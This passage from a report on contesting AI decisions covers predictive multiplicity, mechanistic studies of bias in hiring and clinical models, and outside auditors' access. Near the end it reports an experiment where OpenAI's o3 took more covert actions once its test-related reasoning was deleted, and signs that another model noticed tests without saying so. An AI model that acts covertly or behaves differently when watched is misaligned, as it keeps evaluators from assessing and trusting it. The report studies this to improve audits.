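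Intuitions can also be mistaken. A lender may rightly treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently, and a very high income may come from unstable self-employment.

### Equally good models that disagree

Developers have good reasons for some choices, such as the type of model, but make other choices, such as the random weights that training starts from, arbitrarily. Different choices can produce equally good models that disagree about the same person, which is called predictive multiplicity. A collection of such models is a Rashomon set, named after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event.

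Researchers usually count models as equally good if their error is within a set margin of the original model's, as *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) does. Freiesleben and colleagues prefer to count models that the same development process could have produced, because these also reflect what the developers know about lending. The lender has no good reason to prefer its own model's answer unless it has one for choosing that model over the others.

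This gives a lower bound on the chance of an epistemically incorrect decision:

$$P(\hat d\neq d)\ \ge\ \min\{P(\hat d=1),\ P(\hat d=0)\}$$

The probability P is over the models that the process could have produced. Suppose the lender trains 100 of them, and 38 approve the applicant while 62 refuse her. If approval is correct, 62 models are wrong, and if refusal is correct, 38 are. Either way at least 38 are wrong, so the estimated lower bound is 0.38.

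The calculation assumes that the recorded facts are true, that the lender drew the 100 models at random from its own process without looking at her case, and that the lender's model is another such random draw. With 100 models, the 95% confidence interval for the share that approve runs from about 0.29 to 0.48.

The 0.38 is an estimate of the lowest possible chance that a randomly drawn model gets the applicant's case wrong, and the true chance could be higher. It isn't the chance that her refusal was wrong, because one particular model, her lender's, has already made that decision. Whether the refusal was right depends on how many people like her repay, which can't be worked out from how much the models disagree. Agreement among the models wouldn't prove the decision right either, because the bound would also be zero if all 100 made the same mistake.

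Freiesleben and colleagues hold that multiplicity can be enough to overturn a decision. That seems too strong for a split of 38 to 62, since most of the models still refuse her. The same reasoning would let a lender withdraw loans from approved applicants whom 38 models would have refused. Such a split is better grounds for a review. If the models' scores all lie between 0.72 and 0.78, hers is a close case. If they range from 0.40 to 0.95, the models assess her very differently, and a reviewer should look for more information.

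Such reviews would affect some people more often than others. According to *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026), earlier research found that models disagree most near the cut-off and disproportionately about people from minority groups. Listing every equally good model is usually impossible, but measuring their disagreement can still be practical. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) found that small sets of models could closely approximate the disagreement among roughly two million. The small sets have to vary both the training data and the models' settings.

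### Wrong facts on the record

A lender's records may list an old job, count one debt twice, or include a court judgment against somebody else with the same name. The applicant usually sees only the facts she entered. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want lenders to show applicants the data held about them and give them "what-if access", which lets them run the model on a limited number of alternative inputs.

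An error in the record can overturn a decision only if correcting it would change the outcome. The applicant's recorded £12,000 of debt includes a car loan that she has paid off, but even with no debt she would score only 0.72 and still be refused. Suppose the lender also has an old address for her, and she now lives across the river. With the right postcode she scores 0.78, which is enough for approval, so the lender would have to dispute its own model to defend the refusal.

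Showing that the lender's model approves her on the true facts is probably the strongest evidence a refused applicant could have, since it doesn't require her to dispute the model. Evidence of multiplicity, by contrast, casts doubt on the model. She can still use both, because if the model is reliable, its result on the true facts supports approving her, and if it isn't, the lender has little basis for refusing her.

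Counterfactual explanations are an inefficient way to find errors in the data behind a decision. Huang and Grote imagine a woman, Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because it has the wrong figure for her debts relative to her income. A counterfactual would expose the mistake only if the software generating it happened to pick that variable. The bank could more easily show her the record and ask whether it is right.

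### Facts the model never considered

A decision can follow correctly from everything on the form and still be wrong because the form leaves something out. The loan model uses only income, debt and postcode. Suppose the applicant can prove that she has paid rent on time for ten years, and that the rent was always higher than the loan's instalments. If her chance of repaying is above the cut-off once the lender takes this into account, the rent record is overruling evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues compare such evidence to the drafts and notes that a student accused of cheating shows in her defence.

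They justify using such evidence by the principle of total evidence, the idea that people should base their beliefs on everything they know. They also offer a proof that additional evidence never increases the expected number of normatively incorrect decisions. As stated, the proof works only for a cut-off of 0.5. Suppose 76 of 100 applicants with identical forms would repay. A lender with a cut-off of 0.75 approves them all and makes 24 mistakes. New evidence then divides them into two groups of 50, in which 37 (74%) and 39 (78%) would repay. The lender now refuses the first group, wrongly in 37 cases, and approves the second, wrongly in 11, which doubles its mistakes to 48.

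The principle still holds if mistakes are weighted by cost. A cut-off of 0.75 makes sense for a lender that considers a bad loan three times as costly as a lost customer. On that scale, the total cost falls from 72 (24 bad loans × 3) to 70 (37 lost customers + 11 bad loans × 3). More evidence helps the lender by its own standards, but can also lead the lender to refuse more people who would have repaid.

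Explanations can help people decide which evidence to bring. Huang and Grote describe Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model rates at high risk of chronic fatigue. He learns that the model would not have done so if he ate meat. Vegan diets often contain little iron, so the pattern is generally sensible. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron, so the pattern probably doesn't apply to him. He could use the counterfactual to identify which part of his medical history to mention, though it didn't show that the prediction was wrong. He could do this only because he knew something about iron and thalassaemia.

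Lenders will find this kind of evidence the hardest to assess. None of their models includes ten years of rent payments, so the applicant has to argue that they matter and a person has to judge whether they do. Applicants will tend to submit only what helps them, so the reviewer needs to be able to ask for the rest.

### What would mechanistic evidence add?

Freiesleben and colleagues did not analyse mechanistic interpretability, but they expect it would not be enough on its own either. The argument below extends their framework and is not one of their results.

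A perfect account of every step from the applicant's form to her 0.71 would show how the model arrived at its estimate. It would not show whether the refusal was correct, because that depends on how many borrowers like her repay. The refusal could be correct even if the model's steps were bizarre, or wrong even if any banker would find them sensible. To challenge the decision, the applicant has to add a premise from outside the model.

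| What the trace shows | The premise she adds | What she can argue |
|---|---|---|
| Her postcode activated a feature for ethnicity, which led to the refusal | The lender may not use ethnicity | The lender used a forbidden ground |
| The refusal depended on her recorded address | She has moved | The lender relied on a false fact |
| The model treated "between terms" in her covering letter as unemployment | She has a permanent teaching contract | The model misread a true statement |

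The address case doesn't need the trace, because anyone with what-if access can enter the new postcode. The trace could add more in the other two cases, where the fault is in something the network computes. Changing the postcode on the form can't separate the effect of ethnicity from that of the other things a postcode indicates. The misread letter is like a wrong input value, except that the wrong value arises inside the network and doesn't appear on any record. A researcher could replace the relevant activation with the one the model computes for a clearly employed teacher. If the model then approved the application, the applicant could argue that the lender's own model accepts her when her job is represented correctly. That would require a correctly labelled feature and a realistic intervention. Rewording the letter and running the model again would be an easier test to try first.

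A person challenging a decision may need premises that are harder to establish than anything about the model. Huang and Grote discuss the discrimination case of Kyle Behm, who applied for low-skilled service jobs that used personality tests. The most useful counterfactual for him would be that a better test result would have got him an interview. He would still have to show that his bipolar disorder had lowered the result and that the disorder didn't matter for the work. He could support the second claim with reports from previous jobs, but not with a circuit diagram of the model.

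When the forbidden variable is an input, a counterfactual may be the only trace a person needs. "If you were white, you would have been offered an interview" is a strong ground for complaint even if race wasn't the main reason. But someone has to test the right combination of variables. A model might reject a woman who isn't white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept a white man. Checking every combination of ten such variables would take 1,023 counterfactuals, so a trace that pointed to the likely combinations could save a lot of work.

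### Wider ideas of contestability

*The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics* (Ploug and Holm, 2020) argues that patients should be able to challenge both a diagnosis and how the hospital reached it. The paper derives 13 pieces of information that a patient would need.

| Dimension | What a patient should be able to find out |
|---|---|
| Data | What kinds of personal data the system used, and where they came from |
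| Bias | What data developers trained it on, who labelled them, and what tests for bias it has had |
| Performance | How accurate it is, how anyone tested this, which indicators were most important, what the alternative diagnoses were, and what would lead to a new decision |
| Division of labour | What the system did, what the staff did, and who is responsible |

Very little of this concerns the inside of the model. Ploug and Holm see that as an advantage, because a hospital can meet the requirements without giving up an accurate system. They wrote about medicine, where doctors and patients want the same thing, and suggest that credit decisions may need stronger requirements because the parties' interests conflict.

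An earlier approach, contestability by design, focuses on professionals who use a system. Its proponents recommend introducing systems in phases, letting expert users trace a summary score back to its components, and recording when they disagree. That could help a loan officer notice recurring errors. Ploug and Holm object that the approach concerns the period before anyone is subject to a decision, so it doesn't establish what a patient may ask for afterwards.

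*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) proposes changing the system so that people have something definite to challenge. In the proposed system, Glassbox, a language model reads the documents but doesn't make the decision. It passes its findings to a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and the probabilities that connect them, which experts have specified in advance. The network treats each finding as evidence rather than fact. If 10% of similar applicants are unemployed, and the language model's finding is ten times as likely for an unemployed applicant as for an employed one, the probability that the applicant is unemployed rises to only 53%.

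Leonelli illustrates the design with a claim for benefits. The language model finds that the claimant is unemployed but also finds weak signs of a regular income. The Bayesian network flags the conflict and has the language model recheck the evidence on income. The second check indicates that the claimant received none. The network then gives a probability of 0.87 that the claimant is eligible, and a probability for each legal condition. Somebody who disagrees can dispute a single item, such as the 18 months of contributions on record, through review and appeal.

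This resembles a concept bottleneck model, in which a clerk can correct one score and recalculate the result. It has the same weakness, since nobody can see how the language model got from the documents to its findings. Nobody has built the system, and Leonelli acknowledges that there is no established way to turn a language model's output into the probabilities the network needs. A badly specified network could also produce consistent but wrong results, which officials might trust more than an answer from a language model alone.

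### What a contestable decision pathway needs

Even good evidence can't overturn a decision if the applicant has nowhere to take it. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) lists five points at which a challenge can fail. The applicant may get no explanation, or one she can't check. She may have evidence but no forum that will hear it, or a forum with no standards for deciding. Finally, she may win and see nothing corrected.

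Stewart examined 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions to find out where challenges fail. Challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 resolved cases where they had at least partial access to evidence about the system, and in 1 of the 11 where they had none. These figures can't show that access causes success, because lawyers tend to take cases they can prove and challengers with strong cases are more likely to obtain evidence. In addition, one person classified all the cases, and some totals differ between tables. Still, all four challengers who had a detailed explanation but no access to evidence lost, which fits the idea that an explanation alone achieves little.

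Combining these proposals with the stages of the loan decision gives the following requirements.

| Step | What the lender needs to provide |
|---|---|
| Recording the facts | A copy of the applicant's data with its sources, and a way to correct it |
| Turning facts into numbers | What the software made of each fact, such as the default rate it attached to her postcode |
| Running the model | A stored copy of the version that scored her, what-if queries that she chooses, and the share of equally good models that disagree |
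| Applying the cut-off | The cut-off, the reason for it, and the name of whoever is responsible for it |
| Acting on the result | An account of what the software did and what staff did |
| Hearing a challenge | A place to submit new evidence, and published standards for starting a review and for reversing a decision |
| Reviewing the case | A reviewer with the time, information and authority to reverse the decision |
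| Correcting the mistake | A new decision, a corrected record, and a check for other people affected by the same fault |

What-if queries need limits, because someone who can ask unlimited questions may be able to copy the model or infer private information from it. Stewart suggests 50 queries, which would cover the standard tests for discrimination and leave some for applicants to test their own suspicions. A dishonest lender could answer the queries with a harmless model instead of its real one, much like the disguise that fooled LIME and SHAP, so regulators would have to run unannounced tests. Many applicants also won't know what to ask. Huang and Grote recommend case workers who know the law and the model and can help people choose their questions, though they don't settle how much anyone should pay for this.

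The reviewer matters most. If he can only rerun the model on the same facts, he will get the same score, 0.71. He needs to be able to call the applicant's employer, weigh her rent record and approve the loan despite the score. He shouldn't be the person who refused her or someone whose bonus depends on upholding refusals. If he approves the loan because her address was out of date, the lender also has to correct the address, or she will be refused again the next time she applies.

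## What has mechanistic interpretability shown about consequential decisions?

A loan applicant would have strong grounds for a challenge if a trace showed that the lender's model had refused her because of her inferred ethnicity. Researchers have looked for this kind of evidence in language models that screen job applicants, assess college applications and read hospital notes. They have mostly found general tendencies, most of which they could have found by changing a name or a word and running the model again. Editing a model's activations has sometimes reduced a bias that instructions could not, but in other cases a plain instruction has worked better.

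### A company's name brings out a gap

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave language models 111 real CVs for IT jobs and asked whether to interview each candidate. They submitted every CV under several names, which suggested a Black or White man or woman. Earlier studies had found that telling a model not to discriminate removed racial gaps. Karvonen and Marks tried four versions of that instruction, and they mostly worked when the model saw little more than the CV. But when the researchers added details a real employer would include, such as the company's name, the job's location and text from the company's careers page, the models favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

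To remove the gaps, Karvonen and Marks looked for a direction in the activations that stood for race and another for gender. They ran each model on a separate set of invented scenarios, averaged its activations for each group, and took the difference between the averages. Then they edited the activations at every layer and token while the model read the CVs:

$$v'=v-\sum_{d}\bigl(\langle v,u_d\rangle-b_d\bigr)\,u_d$$

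Here v is the list of activations, u_d is the direction for race or gender (scaled to length 1), ⟨v,u_d⟩ is how far the activations lie along that direction, and b_d is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along it. If White candidates average 4 along the race direction and Black candidates average 2, the edit moves every candidate to 3.

The table gives the racial gap in interview rates for the four models with public weights, averaged over the four instructions. A positive number means the model favoured Black candidates. Every column includes an instruction not to discriminate, so the last two columns compare the instruction alone with the instruction plus the edit.

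| Model | Little context | With details about Meta | With details about Meta, after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | +0.5 points | +2.1 | −0.5 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | +10.3 | +0.2 |
| Gemma-3 27B | +0.5 | +3.8 | +0.5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | +1.9 | +11.6 | −0.6 |

Three commercial models, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o, had average racial gaps of 6 to 9 points with the same details. Outsiders can't edit those models' activations, so only their developers could try the same remedy.

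The edit was less precise than it looks from the averages. With one of the four instructions, the edited Mistral model favoured White candidates by 3.2 points. With another instruction, Gemma-3 12B's gap in favour of women grew from 3.6 to 5.4 points after the edit.

The edit also changed how many people got interviews. Mistral accepted about 34% of White candidates and 46% of Black candidates before the edit, and about 33% of each afterwards, so the gap closed almost entirely because it rejected more Black candidates. Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rates rose from 48% for White candidates and 59% for Black candidates to about 67% for both. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but that doesn't explain why Gemma-3 12B accepted more candidates from both groups. The edit probably altered something else that the model uses to judge candidates. The same model's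 score on a general knowledge test also fell from 73.2% to 69.5%, although two of the other models lost less than half a point.

Swapping the names had already revealed the gaps without any access to the activations. Karvonen and Marks tried to predict from internal features which models would become biased in realistic settings. They saw a suggestive pattern but had only a few models, and their attempts to predict which instructions would fail gave inconsistent results.

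### One CV, two explanations

Claude 4 Sonnet also explained its decisions in writing. In a setting where it favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points, changing the name changed its decision on 63 CVs. Karvonen and Marks found no mention of race or gender in its reasoning for any of them.

One of those CVs described about 20 years of IT work, mostly for the military. When the candidate was called Tamika Williams, the model recommended an interview, and its stated reason was that her technical skills would transfer to a private company. When the candidate was called Todd Baker, the model rejected him and cited his government background as a weakness. If Baker were given that explanation, he might spend two years getting experience at a technology company, even though the same CV under the name Tamika Williams would have got him the interview.

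The name swap is better evidence about his case than the written reasons are, but it isn't conclusive, because a language model can answer the same question differently on different runs. The gap across all the CVs is firmer evidence, but it shows how the model treats groups and can't establish why it rejected him.

### Does the model recognise race without a name?

Removing names from CVs may not prevent racial bias, because other details can also reveal race. Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added membership of an alumni network, either from a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or from a mostly White one in the same city (Georgetown or Emory). Gemma-3 12B and Mistral both favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges by an average of 7.6 points.

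Tests that don't look inside a model can also find this sort of gap. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised CVs in a Singaporean setting and found that languages revealed a candidate's ethnicity, while hobbies and activities revealed their gender. The models favoured CVs that suggested a Chinese or Caucasian man over those that suggested a Malay or Indian woman. Asking the models for reasons did not reliably reduce the bias, and made it worse in some models.

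But a test from outside the model can't easily show why a college matters, since a college may also suggest prestige or a region. Karvonen and Marks could test this inside the model by editing a race direction they had found in scenarios unrelated to these colleges. The edit cut Mistral's gap from 7.6 points to 1.0. They regard this as their best evidence that the models were inferring race. The evidence would be stronger if the edit affected only race, but in Gemma-3 12B the gap went from 7.6 points in favour of the historically Black colleges to 2.1 points the other way, and the acceptance rates rose again.

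Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, give more reason for caution. They tested two much smaller models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, on invented applicants for college places and jobs, each with qualifications and a name that suggested a race. Gemma favoured White and Asian applicants, and Llama favoured Asian and Latino ones, so the direction of racial bias differs from model to model.

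Their method learns which part of the activations represents race. It searches for a set of directions such that copying the activations along them from one applicant to another has the same effect on the decision as swapping the applicants' names. In the best layers, the effects matched about 85% of the time. The researchers then replaced this part of the activations with its average over applicants of all races, or removed it.

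They measured bias by giving each profile a name from each of four groups and taking the standard deviation of the four decisions. The score is this standard deviation averaged over all profiles and multiplied by 100. It is 0 if race never changes a decision and 50 if every profile succeeds for exactly two groups. The table shows Gemma's results for college admissions.

| What the researchers did | Bias score | Change in the acceptance rate |
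|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.5 | — |
| Told the model not to discriminate | 19.6 | −25 points |
| Added that discrimination is illegal and unethical | 23.1 | −13 |
| Told it to disregard affirmative action | 0 | −55 |
| Averaged the race part of the activations | 5.8 | +5 |
| Removed the race part | 2.6 | +8 |

The score of 0 is meaningless because the model got it by rejecting everyone. Averaging was the most reliable internal method. It also lowered the hiring bias score from 8.6 to 5.3, whereas removing the race part made the model reject every job applicant.

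The "race part" takes up 500 of the space's 2,048 dimensions, nearly a quarter, so it probably includes more than race. It also didn't carry over well to new settings. When Nguyen and Tan presented the same facts as a bulleted list, averaging made Gemma reject almost everyone. They report more success when they used the part found for admissions to correct hiring decisions, which lowered the bias score from 7.3 to 2.7. But removing 500 random dimensions lowered it to 4.0, with a similar effect on acceptances, so much of that improvement may have had little to do with race. For Llama, the methods reduced bias in admissions but not in hiring.

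Karvonen and Marks had much more success transferring their directions from invented scenarios to real CVs. They used larger models and edited every layer instead of one, but nobody has established which difference mattered. A company that wants to use either method would therefore have to test it on its own model and forms.

### A difference inside, but not in the decisions

A model might treat groups differently internally and still make equal decisions. Fuentes and Mueller (2026) looked for such cases in two Gemma models and Llama-3-8B in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*. They compared activations for sentences in which people described themselves as experts or beginners, and took the difference as a direction for expertise. They then shifted the activations along this direction while the models judged 111 CVs for an IT job.

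| Model | Hired when pushed towards "beginner" | Hired with no change | Hired when pushed towards "expert" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3 8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

So the direction can change hiring decisions. Fuentes and Mueller report that candidates' positions along it differed by race and gender, but hiring rates did not differ significantly. They conclude that tests of a model's decisions can miss a bias that might surface later, for example after further training.

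This warning is reasonable, but the evidence for it is uneven. In a related experiment, the same models answered work questions from users who mentioned their race or gender. The text describes differences in how expert the models took these users to be, but according to a caption, there were no significant differences by race or gender. The Llama results also weaken the evidence, since the candidates Llama rejected often scored higher for expertise than those it accepted. The direction can push Llama towards a decision even if Llama doesn't normally rely on it, as with Gemma's unknown-name features.

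A rejected candidate could do little with such a finding, because the decisions themselves showed no gap. The finding is more useful to a developer, who could test the model again after each change.

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions*, started with a gap in decisions and then looked inside the models for its source. They tested 29 models on invented candidates for 177 occupations. Models with the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than others. Comparing ten pairs of models with and without this training showed that it increased all three effects.

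In one such pair, Olmo-3-32B, Wang and colleagues measured how much training had changed each group's effect on the hiring decision at each layer. By the last layer, training had moved the decision towards hiring for women (+0.267) and Black candidates (+0.440), and slightly away from it for disabled candidates (−0.083). Averaged over all layers, the change for disability was positive, but smaller than the other two. Olmo's training data is public, and its safety examples contained less material supporting equality for disabled people than for the other groups. The internal measurements locate the change in the later layers, but otherwise add little to the comparison of decisions. They also don't show that the shortage of such examples caused the difference between groups, because that would require retraining the model with more of them.

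Unlike some other hiring tests, *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) found that a model gave minimal weight to gender and ethnicity. The experiment was early-stage and looked only at the model's recommendations.

### Race in hospital notes

In medicine, the most direct evidence comes from Ahsan and Wallace (2025), *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*. They ran two Gemma-2 models on hospital discharge summaries and used sparse autoencoders to turn the activations into features. They then trained a probe to find the features that best predicted whether a patient was Black or White, though only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race.

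The most predictive feature in each model responded to phrases such as "African American". It also responded to conditions that are more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy, and to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and imprisonment. Examining the feature revealed the link with cocaine without anyone having to suspect it in advance, which a name swap would not have done.

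The researchers found it only because they read the passages in hospital notes that activated the feature. Existing labels came from general text and could be badly wrong for hospital notes. Neuronpedia labelled one feature "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", but in the notes it responded to heart valve replacements.

Ahsan and Wallace tested whether the race feature affected the models' answers by strengthening it while the models read 500 accounts of hospital stays and judged whether each patient might become belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Strengthening a feature for White patients changed the share by −1 and +9 points, respectively. The models had to state the patient's race before answering, and with the race feature strengthened, they usually said that the patient was Black. None of their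 explanations mentioned race as a reason.

These effects are large, but they don't show how the models treat real Black patients. The feature also responds to gunshot wounds and arrests, so strengthening it may have suggested violence to the models directly as well as through race. The models also gave these answers with the feature artificially strengthened, not from the doctors' notes alone.

A simpler test showed that race did affect the models' answers on ordinary inputs. The researchers wrote "African-American" or "white" into otherwise identical notes, then asked whether the patient was at risk of a given condition. They did the same with 100 invented patients who all needed pain relief. Race changed the balance between "yes" and "no" in all five combinations of model and task. On pain relief, the smaller model leaned towards treating Black patients, while the larger one leaned against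 it.

The researchers then tried to reduce the bias by switching off race features and, separately, by telling the models not to rely on race or stereotypes. Switching off one feature worked better than the instruction on an easy task, in which the models invented a typical patient with a given condition.

| Condition in the invented case | Black patients before | After the instruction | With the race feature off |
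|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

The instruction significantly reduced the racial difference in four of the five more realistic comparisons and overcorrected in the fifth. Switching off seven or nine race features had no effect in three comparisons and very little in the other two. For fibroids, switching them off reduced the 0.51 gap in the larger model's scores by only 0.05.

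This is the opposite of what happened with the CVs. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race is spread across many features in a long clinical note and mixed up with medical concepts. Removing all of these features could damage the diagnosis, because a feature such as high blood pressure in pregnancy carries information about both race and the diagnosis. They first edited features in only one layer, but editing five didn't help either. So a hospital should try a plain instruction before an internal edit, and check whichever it uses by changing the race in its own notes.

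### One answer about one patient

Anthropic's attribution graphs give a rare internal explanation of a single piece of medical advice. Khosravi's *Beyond Explainability* recounts how the researchers described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen and mildly abnormal liver tests. They prompted the model for the one other symptom a doctor should ask about, and the model's answer was disturbed vision.

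The graph connected the facts in the case to features for pregnancy, high blood pressure and liver conditions. These led to a feature for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, which led to features for its other signs, including disturbed vision. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia feature, the model shifted to a bile duct or gallbladder problem and suggested asking about loss of appetite.

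That change is good evidence that the model reached its question through a diagnosis it had not written down. Knowing this could help a doctor, who might accept every fact in the case but disagree with the diagnosis. But she could probably have guessed the diagnosis from the question, and the obvious first step was to ask the model which condition it had in mind. The graph's advantage is that the researchers could test the answer. Khosravi, a radiology resident, hopes that similar methods will let hospitals audit how imaging models reason, which a heatmap over a scan can't show, but one well-chosen case doesn't establish how often these methods would succeed.

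### Nobody gave the explanations to the people concerned

None of these studies gave an explanation to the person a decision was about. The CVs were real but had invented names, the college applicants were fictional, and the hospital patients had gone home before any model read their notes. The studies therefore offer no evidence about whether a mechanistic explanation helps someone understand a decision or get it reversed.

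They do suggest how difficult that would be. Suppose an employer using Gemma-3 12B rejected a White man, and he asked the employer to rerun his application with the race direction edited. If the model accepted him, he might conclude that he had been rejected because of his race. But the edit raised acceptance rates for Black candidates as well, so the model might have accepted him for a reason unrelated to race. He would learn more by asking the employer to run his CV several times under different names.

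## Who can produce, check and understand a mechanistic explanation?

An employer can rerun a CV under different names on any model it can query. But an employer or a court would need help from the company that built Claude or GPT-4o to edit a race direction inside the model.

### Who can look inside

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) classifies investigators by what they can obtain. The table applies this classification to a loan refusal made by a language model that the lender rents from another company.

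| Who is investigating | What they typically have | Can they trace the refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| The company that built the model | Weights, training data and training records | Yes |
| The lender | Prompts, logs and a record of any tools the model used | No |
| A regulator or court | Inputs and outputs | Only if the company cooperates |

The applicant has even less, because she has seen one output and can't run the model again.

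A lender could get the weights by using an open model. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes that competition is making AI companies more secretive, but lists Llama 4, Qwen and DeepSeek as at least partly open. The lender would still need transcoders for that model and someone who knows how to use them.

### Are inputs and outputs enough for an audit?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than black-box access, which only lets them send the model inputs and read its outputs. Auditors can find failures this way, but they can't rule out others, however many queries they run. A model that reasons in a biased way can also pass a simple statistical test for discrimination, and a company that knows the test can adjust the model to pass it.

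They give the example of an auditor who suspects that a chatbot panders to its users' politics. If no classifier could tell from the activations whether a user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, the auditor would have stronger evidence against pandering than test conversations could provide. The same approach would rarely clear a lender of using applicants' postcodes, though, because a classifier could probably detect the postcode in the activations even if the model ignored it.

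*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) agrees that some audits need deeper access but argues for black-box access as the minimum. Black-box access works on any kind of model, carries less risk than deeper access, and shows how the system behaves in practice. The last advantage is now less certain, because recent models sometimes behave differently when they detect a test.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment on OpenAI's model o3. When researchers deleted the passages in o3's reasoning suggesting that it was in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Models can also detect a test without any sign of it in their writing. Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview found signs of this in the activations at a rate of 6.5%, but written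 mentions of a test at a rate of only 0.8%.

Apollo Research therefore wants outside evaluators to have access to activations and to anything else a company's own evaluators use. Apollo carries out evaluations itself, so it has an interest in the outcome, and it is concerned with AI agents that deceive people, not with loans. Someone auditing a lender could avoid much of the problem by submitting test applications that look exactly like real ones.

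### Opening a model without giving it away

Companies worry that outsiders would leak their models. Casper and colleagues describe several ways to let an auditor run tests without taking a copy of the model. For example, the company could give her a mock model to develop her tests on, then run the finished tests on the real one. She might write a program that looks for features representing districts with high default rates, patches them and reports how the decision changes. But she would have to trust the company to run the program on the model that refused the applicant. Some results could also allow an outsider to reconstruct the weights, so Casper and colleagues want a procedure for settling disputes about particular requests.

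Alternatively, the auditor could work at the company's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities, and financial auditors already see sensitive records under confidentiality agreements and rules on conflicts of interest.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes three levels of access, which it links to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The lowest, black-box access with minimal information, might be enough to evaluate a minor update to a model. The highest includes full access to the model's internals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that outsiders' access depends on the developer's discretion, is often limited to queries, and rarely extends to the internals.

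### What AI companies promised in 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised independent evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

On 29 September, executives from six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits each company to work with an external auditor or evaluator, who will assess whether its safety controls work. As National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out, the accord is voluntary, sets no technical standard for what auditors must test, and doesn't identify the auditors. The dangers it lists, which include cyberattacks and chemical threats, are very different from an individual decision such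 as refusing a loan.

Anthropic announced its first arrangement, with METR, on 15 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks and incidents. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may object to these publicly. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but that the company will generally try to share it if there is a strong enough reason.

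These limits could prevent METR from tracing a decision. A researcher can't draw a circuit without knowing how the model's parts connect, and neither CNA nor Clubic mentions access to weights or activations. If a lender used Claude, the applicant's form would presumably count as customer data, so METR couldn't examine the decision to refuse her even if it had every other kind of access. The arrangement may well make Anthropic's models safer, but it gives lenders, courts and applicants no access.

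### The cost of tracing one decision

Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 people a year and each trace takes three hours, in line with the few hours that Anthropic's researchers needed for a short prompt. Tracing every refusal would take 30,000 hours a year, or about 17 people working full time. If people contested 1% of refusals and the lender traced only those, the work would take 300 hours, which one person could do in about two months. These figures assume that every trace succeeds and that a loan application takes no longer to trace than a short prompt.

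Explaining a decision takes much more work if the model reasons at length before deciding, because an attribution graph explains only one output token. Suppose the model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning and then "refuse". The graph for "refuse" might lead back to the words "her income looks unstable", which the model wrote 500 tokens earlier. To find out why it wrote them, a researcher would need a graph for each of those words, and these graphs might lead to still earlier words. Claude 3.5 Haiku averages about 235 active features per token, so 2,000 tokens of reasoning would involve about 470,000 active features.

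The method's failure to capture attention also matters more in a long text, where much of the decision may depend on which earlier passages the model used. On a second run, the model might write different reasoning and approve the applicant, so a complete trace of the first run would explain only one of several ways the model could have reasoned.

An agent that uses tools takes some steps outside the network. It might request an applicant's credit record, search for their employer and then refuse the loan. If the credit agency returned somebody else's record, the lender could find the mistake at once in its log of tool calls, but not by tracing the model's computation.

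A more practical approach is to start by finding where the decision seemed to change. A researcher could delete or rewrite one passage of the reasoning, let the model continue from there several times, and count the refusals, much as the o3 experiment did with thoughts about testing. She could then trace only the few tokens where the change seemed to happen. This would still leave the rest of the reasoning unexplained. Barez and colleagues warn that the "interpretability gap", the difference between what models do and what people understand about how they do it, may widen as models grow.

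### Can AI agents do the explaining?

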